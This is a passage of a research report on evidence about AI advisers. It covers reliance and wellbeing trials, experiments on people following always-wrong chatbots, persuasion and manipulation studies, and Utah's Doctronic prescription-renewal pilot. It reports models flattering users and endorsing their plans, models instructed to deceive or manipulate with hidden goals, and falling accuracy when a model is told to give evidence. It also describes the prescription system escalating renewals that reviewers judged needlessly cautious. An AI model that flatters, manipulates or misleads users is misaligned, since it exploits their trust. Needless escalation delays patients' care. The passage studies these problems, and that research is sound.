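Few participants were in crisis, and an average could hide serious harm to a small number of people, so the researchers also counted how many participants became markedly more depressed or anxious. About 6–8% did in every group, including the control. This is evidence against a large effect, but with only about 250 people in the control group, the trial could easily have missed an increase of three percentage points. The filter also removed the messages most likely to harm someone, a protection ChatGPT's ordinary users did not have. The trial therefore can't test the allegations in the lawsuits against OpenAI, many of which concern vulnerable people and long periods of use.

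The control group also talked to an AI, so comparing the two groups would not reveal any benefit or harm that both kinds of conversation share. But well-being in both groups was roughly back at its starting level by the second survey, so a large shared benefit is unlikely. Some trials of therapy chatbots did find a benefit, but many of those used people on a waiting list as the control group, which may help explain the different result.

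The well-being score could also have been too broad to show a real improvement. It combined 90 questions, and people's scores barely changed relative to one another over the weeks. Someone who books a dental appointment has solved a problem but may still give almost the same answers about sleep, work and friends.

### Trials that observed behaviour

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included a group that received no advice and recorded people's actual choices, both of which the British trial lacked. About 420 people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

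People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but its advice had no clear effect on how much they donated. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the trial was small and could have missed a real effect in which the AI reduced donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

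The transcripts suggest one reason why people could like the advice without changing their decision. The AI endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Some of the 75.6% counted as following the advice in the British trial may have carried out a plan they already had, after hearing that it was a good one.

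Donating to charity is very different from making a decision about one's own health or marriage. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment that is closer to daily life. The experiment gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and tracked their behaviour. Access made no material difference to whether they attended appointments, bought medication or completed diagnostic tests, but patients with access said they were less likely to comply with medical advice.

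Only 17% of the patients with access to the chatbot used it, so even a sizeable effect on users would look small across the whole group. A 10-percentage-point rise in attendance among users, for example, would have raised attendance among everyone with access by only about 1.7 points. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering patients a chatbot than about its effect on those who use it.

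### Trials of repeated use

Several researchers from the British trial also worked on a longer one, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed government policy. The researchers also varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and how warm and friendly it was, controlling the warmth by adjusting the model's internal workings.

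A month of conversations with the AI about personal matters did not improve people's emotional health. People who had these conversations ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who had talked about policy. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused direct harm. That comparison is less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-off and month-long studies. Neither the AI's warmth nor its memory affected emotional or social health.

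People who discussed personal topics with the AI came to rely on it more over four weeks, even as they rated it less helpful. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. In the first week, this group scored 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. This is the clearest evidence that compliance can rise while benefit falls, though the reliance scores are self-reported.

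The researchers also directly observed whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did. Their odds were about twice those of people who had talked to it once.

Other trials have found that repeated use changes whom people turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported being less satisfied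 with their real social interactions.

By the end of Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those who used the ordinary version or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking other people. Users of the version with a survey profile did not, so this effect may depend on the chatbot's design.

It is less clear whether such a shift makes people unhappier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, with 439 responses at follow-up, and reports that sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But a survey can't rule out that people who are already becoming isolated turn to chatbots for company. In the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier AI had no detectable effect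 on loneliness or social connection.

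## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI adviser is wrong

In a laboratory, unlike in the British trial, researchers can choose questions with known answers and decide in advance when the adviser will be wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this. People learned to discount a chatbot that kept giving wrong answers if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, they followed an always-wrong chatbot about as often as an always-right one.

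### How researchers measure influence

In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, receives advice and then answers again. Comparing the two answers separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the adviser all along. When there are only a few possible answers, researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's. When the answer is a number, they often calculate the weight of advice:

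weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a man who needs a knee operation expects to be off work for 4 weeks. A chatbot tells him to expect 12, and he revises his estimate to 10. The weight of advice is (10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.75, so he moved three-quarters of the way towards the chatbot's answer. A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

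The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight measures how far the estimate moved towards the advice, not whether it became more accurate. If the man is off work for 11 weeks, the advice will have reduced his error from 7 weeks to 1. If he is back after 5 weeks, it will have increased his error from 1 week to 5. The weight is 0.75 in both cases.

The formula also gives odd results when the advice is close to the initial answer. Someone who expects 11 weeks, hears 12 and settles on 14 has a weight of 3. Researchers therefore often drop such cases and limit the rest to values between 0 and 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, did both and found average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Estimating a single weight from all the forecasts instead gave 0.55 for the personal AI. Weights from different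 studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way.

These measures don't fit conversations with chatbots well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a chatbot may argue for both options, and a user may accept its reasoning but reject its recommendation. The chatbot may also change how someone thinks about a problem before they have an initial answer to record. Questions about relationships or careers may have no correct answer to compare the advice with. The paper recommends measuring what happens to people days or weeks later, as the British trial did.

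### The four experiments

Jones and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using 30 questions with two possible answers each, on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or on day 9, which is the correct answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, no better than guessing.

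Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

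The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

| Share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
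|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: AI, with feedback** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2: AI, no feedback** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3: AI, with feedback** | 67% | – | 21% |
| **Experiment 3: AI, no feedback** | 38% | – | 48% |
| **Experiment 3: one-line hint, with feedback** | 25% | – | 6% |
| **Experiment 3: one-line hint, no feedback** | 19% | – | 16% |
| **Experiment 4: AI, with feedback** | 90% | 55% | – |
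| **Experiment 4: human, with feedback** | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are highest in the first two experiments because the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always defended the wrong answer. This experiment also randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so it provides the best evidence that feedback made the difference.

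### What the gap between the rates measures

People who rely on an adviser appropriately should follow a good one more often than a bad one. In the third experiment, people who got feedback telling them the answers followed the good AI 67% of the time and the bad one 21%, a gap of 46 percentage points. Without feedback, people followed the good AI 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By this measure, people relied on the AI appropriately only when they got feedback.

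However, the gap is an indirect measure of appropriate reliance, because both advisers were wrong in the final conversation. It was reasonable to follow an adviser that had been right four times out of four, even though its advice was wrong this time. The gap measures whether people learn from an adviser's record, not whether they can recognise a wrong answer.

A more direct measure compares how often people accept right and wrong advice when the adviser's record doesn't help them tell the two apart. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 10 points. The gap was 75 points for Omar, the selective user in the earlier example, who followed 95% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice.

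This gap depended on how sure people were before the conversation. The researchers estimate a gap of about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident and about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident. This is worrying because people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

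People sometimes rejected an adviser's errors without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. In the third experiment's early conversations, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the right answers they had initially disagreed with, but only 48% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet by the fifth conversation, those who had heard four wrong answers trusted the adviser no less than those who had heard four right ones. A user who notices a chatbot's mistake about her own job may therefore still believe what it tells her about her medicines.

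Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with it in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. After it had given four correct answers, the rate was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. This comparison probably understates the effect of those correct answers, because the AI was right more often in the first conversation than in the last. With a better-matched starting point, the rate rose from 74% to 90%.

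People's ratings of an adviser didn't always match their behavior. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice in the last conversation. They also considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to defend wrong answers. Feedback can therefore help people notice that an adviser is failing without showing them whether the problem is its competence or its alignment.

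### Comparisons with hints and human advisers

Some participants in the third experiment received only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Overall, 17% of them switched in the final round, compared with 42% of those who talked with the chatbot. When participants got feedback, a good record made the one-line messages more persuasive too, and there was no clear evidence that it helped the chatbot more. The chatbot was more convincing because it could argue, but the experiment doesn't show that talking to it built any special kind of trust.

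In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, whom the researchers also told which answer to defend. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record made a large difference for the AI but no significant difference for the humans. One likely reason is that the human advisers often explained right answers badly. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

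The result suggests why wrong advice from a chatbot may be harder to spot. In the final conversation, people accepted 65% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones from human advisers, compared with 78% and 63% from the AI. The gap between right and wrong answers was therefore 32 points for human advisers and 15 for the AI, though that difference could be chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time. People seem to argue poorly for things they don't believe, while GPT-5 wrote fluent arguments for either side. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of the subject, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an AI over a nurse or a financial adviser.

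### Flattery and resistance to it

To find out what made an adviser persuasive, Jones and colleagues used another LLM to label features of 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. Flattery was the most consistent predictor of persuasion. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that they adopted its answer were about 2.5 times as high. This held after the researchers accounted for what the participant had already written, including any open disagreement. Acknowledging a participant's view without flattery ("that's a common thought") predicted a failure to persuade.

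The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An AI might flatter people who already sound friendly, and friendly people might be easier to persuade. The British trial found a similar association, but it did not assign flattery at random either. Flattery can't be the main source of the AI's influence. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, but GPT-5 was still highly persuasive. Removing flattery, as OpenAI tried to do after the GPT-4o update, would therefore leave most of the risk that people follow wrong advice.

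People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the adviser. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at it, even though they had answered more questions on those subjects correctly on their own.

### Limits of the experiments

The central finding about missing feedback comes from psychology students at one American university. The fourth experiment recruited older adults online and confirmed that people learn from feedback, but it gave everyone feedback. The groups were also small. The comparison between 38% and 48% is based on 97 people, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from a good record.

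Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and a wrong answer about sourdough has no consequences. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital might check the advice elsewhere, or might be too frightened to think clearly. People may also be harder to persuade about a marriage or a religious belief than about a puzzle. The researchers measured answers immediately, after five short conversations in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what people learn about a chatbot over months of use.

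The advisers were also unrealistic, because the researchers told them to defend a side. A chatbot that is wrong without such instructions might express doubt or change its answer when the user asks again, which would help the user notice the mistake. It might also be more convincing, because it doesn't have to argue against its own reasoning. The models sometimes conceded despite instructions to persist, including in 54% of the conversations where they had to argue that the sourdough starter was half its final size on day 5.

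People do respond to the quality of an adviser's reasons in some settings. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of personalised advice cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. The danger in the puzzle experiments was that the AI could justify wrong answers well.

### Which advisers give people a chance to learn

Jones and colleagues note that real-life feedback often comes late, can be explained in several ways or never arrives. When users can check the system's answer within minutes, as with a spreadsheet formula, they can learn when to trust it, much as participants did when they saw the correct answers.

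People get slower and less clear feedback on advice about money and careers. It may take decades to find out whether a pension investment was wise, and a good choice can still lose money in a falling market. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. People may never get clear feedback on advice about personal relationships.

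Feedback on medical advice can be worse than no feedback. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone with chest pain to rest at home, and one in twenty of them has something dangerous. The other nineteen recover and have reason to think the advice was good. Someone who asks four times has about an 81% chance (0.95^4) of being fine every time. If they are, they have the same experience as the participants whose adviser was right four times in a row, even though this chatbot gives everyone the same answer and can't recognise an emergency.

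A clinic can detect rare harms that an individual patient can't, because it can follow up thousands of cases. Penda Health's researchers, for example, phoned patients two weeks after their visits. So when advice can cause rare or delayed harm, someone other than the user has to collect the evidence and pass it on.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser made an error, and in some of those an AI assistant caught it. The final schedule was always valid, but people trusted the adviser less after an error and did not trust the AI more for correcting it. If patients respond the same way, watching an AI correct a doctor would lower their trust in the doctor without raising their trust in the AI.

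### Larger experiments on persuasion

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice a bad adviser. A larger group of experiments has measured how much an AI can change people's opinions when it is instructed to persuade them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively, including 56 elite debaters. Salvi and others (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. The survey paper *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed.

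| Experiment | What researchers measured | Result | When they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political issues (2025)** | Agreement with a statement, 0–100 | Average shift of about 9 points | Immediately; 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| **AI and elite debaters (2026)** | Agreement with a statement, 0–100 | AI shifted people 4.6 points more than debaters did | Immediately |
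| **Debates with GPT-4 (2025)** | Agreement with the opponent | GPT-4 with personal information did better than humans in 64% of the pairs that differed | Immediately |
| **Conspiracy theories** | Strength of belief in the theory | Belief fell by about 21% | Effect persisted at 10 days and 2 months |

The shifts are smaller than those in the puzzle experiments, where confidence sometimes moved by more than 40 points. One reason is that the puzzle adviser always disagreed with the participant in the last conversation, which left more room for confidence to change. Similarly, the average shift in the 2025 political experiments was about 9 points overall but 15 among people who had initially disagreed. People may also give up an answer about physics more easily than a political opinion.

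The experiments differ on how much personal information helps an AI persuade people. In an early version of the debate study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 had no significant advantage over human opponents unless it was given personal information about the person it was debating. In the far larger political experiments, personal information added only about 0.4 points. The British trial also found a small effect, so the larger advantage in the debates looks less typical.

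In the 2026 experiments, AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did by text. But Maier and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-5.5 had no clear effect on donations to a malaria charity. They told the model to stay on the topic but didn't give it a side to argue. The studies differ in other ways too, but how well an AI persuades people when instructed to is probably a poor estimate of how much an ordinary AI adviser changes what they do.

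### Telling persuasion from manipulation

An adviser that changes someone's mind may have helped them, so the size of the change can't show whether the influence was legitimate. The conspiracy experiment used conversation to weaken beliefs that were probably false, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their aim and offers facts and reasons the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers treat manipulation as a harm in itself, separate from any harm that follows if the person acts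 against their own interests.

To measure both, the team at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two invented food supplements. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

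The researchers then used an LLM to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. Yet the two changed people's views on policy about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much a system will influence people.

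The AI also had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on health. The manipulative version persuaded more people to change their preferred supplement than the cards did, but neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. A company can't assume that a model that passes such a test on politics is safe as a financial adviser.

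The count of tactics does not measure whether the model is open about its aim, which is an important part of the definition. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal. This was true even in the roughly nine in ten replies where the less manipulative version used none of the eight tactics. The holiday assistant that favours airlines which pay its developer could pass a check for these tactics by describing their flights politely and accurately.

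Arguments full of facts can also mislead. In the 2025 political experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave this instruction to one version of GPT-4o, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The amount of information mattered more. In the later experiments with debaters, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Someone who receives that much material at once can hardly examine it, even if every sentence is true.

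Misleading statements that are technically true are also hard to label. When two of the researchers in the puzzle experiments read the same conversations, they agreed less about these statements than about any other feature. Asking users doesn't solve the problem, because a flattering adviser would probably score well. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that people rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them.

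If rational persuasion by definition depends on reasons that survive scrutiny, a better test would be to show participants the adviser's instructions and a list of its false claims, then ask for their answer again. People who had changed their minds for good reasons should mostly keep their new view. Akbulut and colleagues took their measurements before they explained their deception.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically do that much harm to volunteers, so they measure small changes in preference instead and have to guess what such changes would mean for someone's savings or health.

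## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. A physician checks every renewal, but the state plans to reduce these checks in stages if the system does well. In the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. This suggests that the system usually reaches the same conclusion as a doctor with the same information, but it doesn't show that the information was complete or that patients came to no harm.

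As long as a physician approves each renewal, the system is an adviser to that physician. It will become an agent when it can send prescriptions to pharmacies without waiting for approval.

### From request to pharmacy

Suppose the woman with the tight chest lives in Utah and has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, describes how she would request a renewal. She creates an account, proves her identity and uploads a photo of the label on her pill bottle. The system reads the name, drug and dose from the photo, then looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. If that prescription is newer than the label and has a different dose, the system passes the case to a physician.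 This check should prevent the earlier example's mistake, in which an agent ordered tablets of the wrong strength.

The system then asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests her treatment requires. It also asks about allergies and checks for dangerous interactions with her other medicines. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it escalates the request to a physician, who decides. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human at any point.

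The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed two: butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The list excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because of their potential for abuse, such as opioids). The system may not start a new treatment or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video before getting another.

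### How the sandbox suspends the law

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription. Doctronic can operate because of the state's regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product under supervision while the state sets aside a rule that would otherwise forbid it. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the sandbox's main purpose is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. Both the office and the agency that enforces a rule must sign any waiver of it.

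Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxed some rules on telehealth. All other laws still apply, including those on privacy, and patients can still sue. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and the company must either carry insurance for malpractice claims involving AI or show that it can pay them itself. Under the agreement, the division won't enforce its professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who relies on the system without dealing with the patient, although the office's FAQ says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". A patient could still sue the physician. Michelle Mello, a professor of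 health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind the AI shares the responsibility. If trust in an AI system depends on someone being accountable for it, patients have reason to want this question settled before physicians stop checking each renewal.

### The three phases

The original agreement reduced human review as the number of patients grew.

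| Phase | Who checks the renewals | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| **2** | A physician reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| **3** | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Rest of the pilot |

Accounts of phase 2 differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as checks on a 10% sample, with random sampling following in phase 3. In an April 2026 letter to its medical board, the state described phase 2 as a clinician reviewing each prescription soon after it is issued, which is closer to the agreement.

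The difference would matter to patients. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are seriously wrong. If physicians review all 1,000 afterwards, they have a chance to catch every error, although some patients may already have taken the medicine. If they review a random 10%, they will see one of the 10 errors on average, with a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing none.

The state has also changed the rule for leaving phase 1. Each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The drug list in the agreement has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If these are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reached phase 2, compared with 250 under a single overall threshold.

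Neither rule sets a standard the system must meet. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system, but it gives no minimum rate. The office does set a standard for its newer pilots in which AI systems diagnose patients and start treatment. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. A company can apply to move past this stage only when physicians agree with its system at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed 91% of the time, which would not meet that standard.

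Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, and neither the company nor the state appears to have announced a move to phase 2. The agreement ran for a year, until October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, renewal is not automatic, and the office decides whether to continue.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the system's decisions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. When a reviewer did not accept a recommended renewal, a second physician looked at the case. The table gives the percentages as numbers per 1,000 requests.

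| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | 720 |
| First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| First reviewer wanted more information, but second reviewer accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither reviewer accepted the renewal | 22 |
| **System escalated to a physician** | 280 |
| Reviewer agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Reviewer considered the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

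The last two numbers are correct only if every escalation was for a clinical reason. If some had other causes, such as a technical problem, both numbers would be lower.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the results only as percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The margin of error depends on how many cases physicians reviewed. For the 91%, it would be about 4 percentage points either way with 200 recommended renewals and about 8 points with 50.

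The results suggest that the system can tell routine requests from difficult ones. Reviewers thought 91% of the requests it recommended were suitable for renewal, compared with 31% of those it escalated.

The 87 overly cautious escalations made patients wait for a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to see it reduced. A less cautious system might also approve some of the 193 requests that reviewers thought a physician should see. The company would then need to measure agreement again, since the 91% applies only to the system before the change.

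### What agreement with physicians proves

The state's data sheet also reports that at least one of the two reviewers accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. But second reviewers saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise this rate. If they had reviewed every recommendation and been as strict as the first reviewers, they would also have questioned 9%. Because both reviewers questioned 3%, at least one would have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have accepted only 85%.

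The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because no system can agree perfectly with doctors who disagree among themselves. It would be more convincing if the reviewers didn't work for Doctronic, because they know that a high rate of agreement brings their employer closer to phase 2. They may have judged every case honestly, but the data can't rule out bias. The experiments with flawed advice also showed that doctors who see an AI's recommendation before deciding sometimes adopt its errors.

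A more serious problem is that reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. Suppose the woman's kidneys are failing but she has no symptoms. A recent blood test at another hospital shows the problem, but the result isn't in Surescripts and she doesn't mention it. The system recommends renewing her lisinopril at the usual dose, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong. The case counts as agreement, although both missed the kidney failure. When reviewers questioned a renewal, they often wanted this kind of information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable, but nobody knows how often they should have asked for it and didn't.

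The agreement rate also doesn't show what happened to patients. After about three months, the office reported on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as nonexistent, minor or minor to moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that could be exploited deliberately, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner may go to a hospital where nobody knows that an AI system was involved in the last renewal.

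The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and promised to track whether patients got and took their medicines on time, as well as safety and costs. By the three-month update, the office had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases. The benefits matter as much as the errors, since some patients might otherwise have gone without their medicine. To compare the risk of errors with the risk of patients going without medicine, the state could randomly assign patients to Doctronic or to the usual renewal process and follow both groups for several months.

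The evidence from before the launch had similar weaknesses. Doctronic's proposal cites its own team's study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These figures again measure agreement, and for a different task. Someone with a new sore throat needs a diagnosis, whereas a renewal mainly requires finding out what has changed since a doctor chose the drug.

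### What a review of 250 cases can show

If physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find none that would have seriously harmed the patient, the true rate of such renewals could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 100,000 renewals in the group would include 1,200 dangerous ones. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, physicians would need to review 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

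Even the 1.2% upper limit may be too low, because the original agreement counted patients and the new rule counts prescriptions. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Two renewals for the same person are not independent, since a kidney problem that the system misses in the first interview may also affect the second. If the 250 prescriptions in a group came from 125 patients, the upper limit would be closer to 2.4%.

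Some drugs in a group are also riskier than others. The agreement's class of blood thinners and related drugs includes aspirin and apixaban, a more powerful drug that can cause severe bleeding. If only 60 of the 250 renewals were for apixaban, the limit for apixaban alone would be 5%.

The calculation covers only dangers that a reviewer could recognise from the system's interview and the prescription record. It also doesn't apply to less serious disagreements, because those have already occurred. If the system had been in phase 2 during the first five months, 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though the first reviewer wanted more information. Most of these patients might have been fine, but the doctor would have asked for that information after the prescription was sent.

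### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a panel of physicians and physician assistants that advises the state, called on April 20 for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, not paperwork, because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has side effects and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without this assessment may spend years on an outdated treatment.

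According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave blood thinners as an example, because they become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith, a family physician, said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day, said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that many of their suggestions had gone into it. Officials also pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and invited it to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

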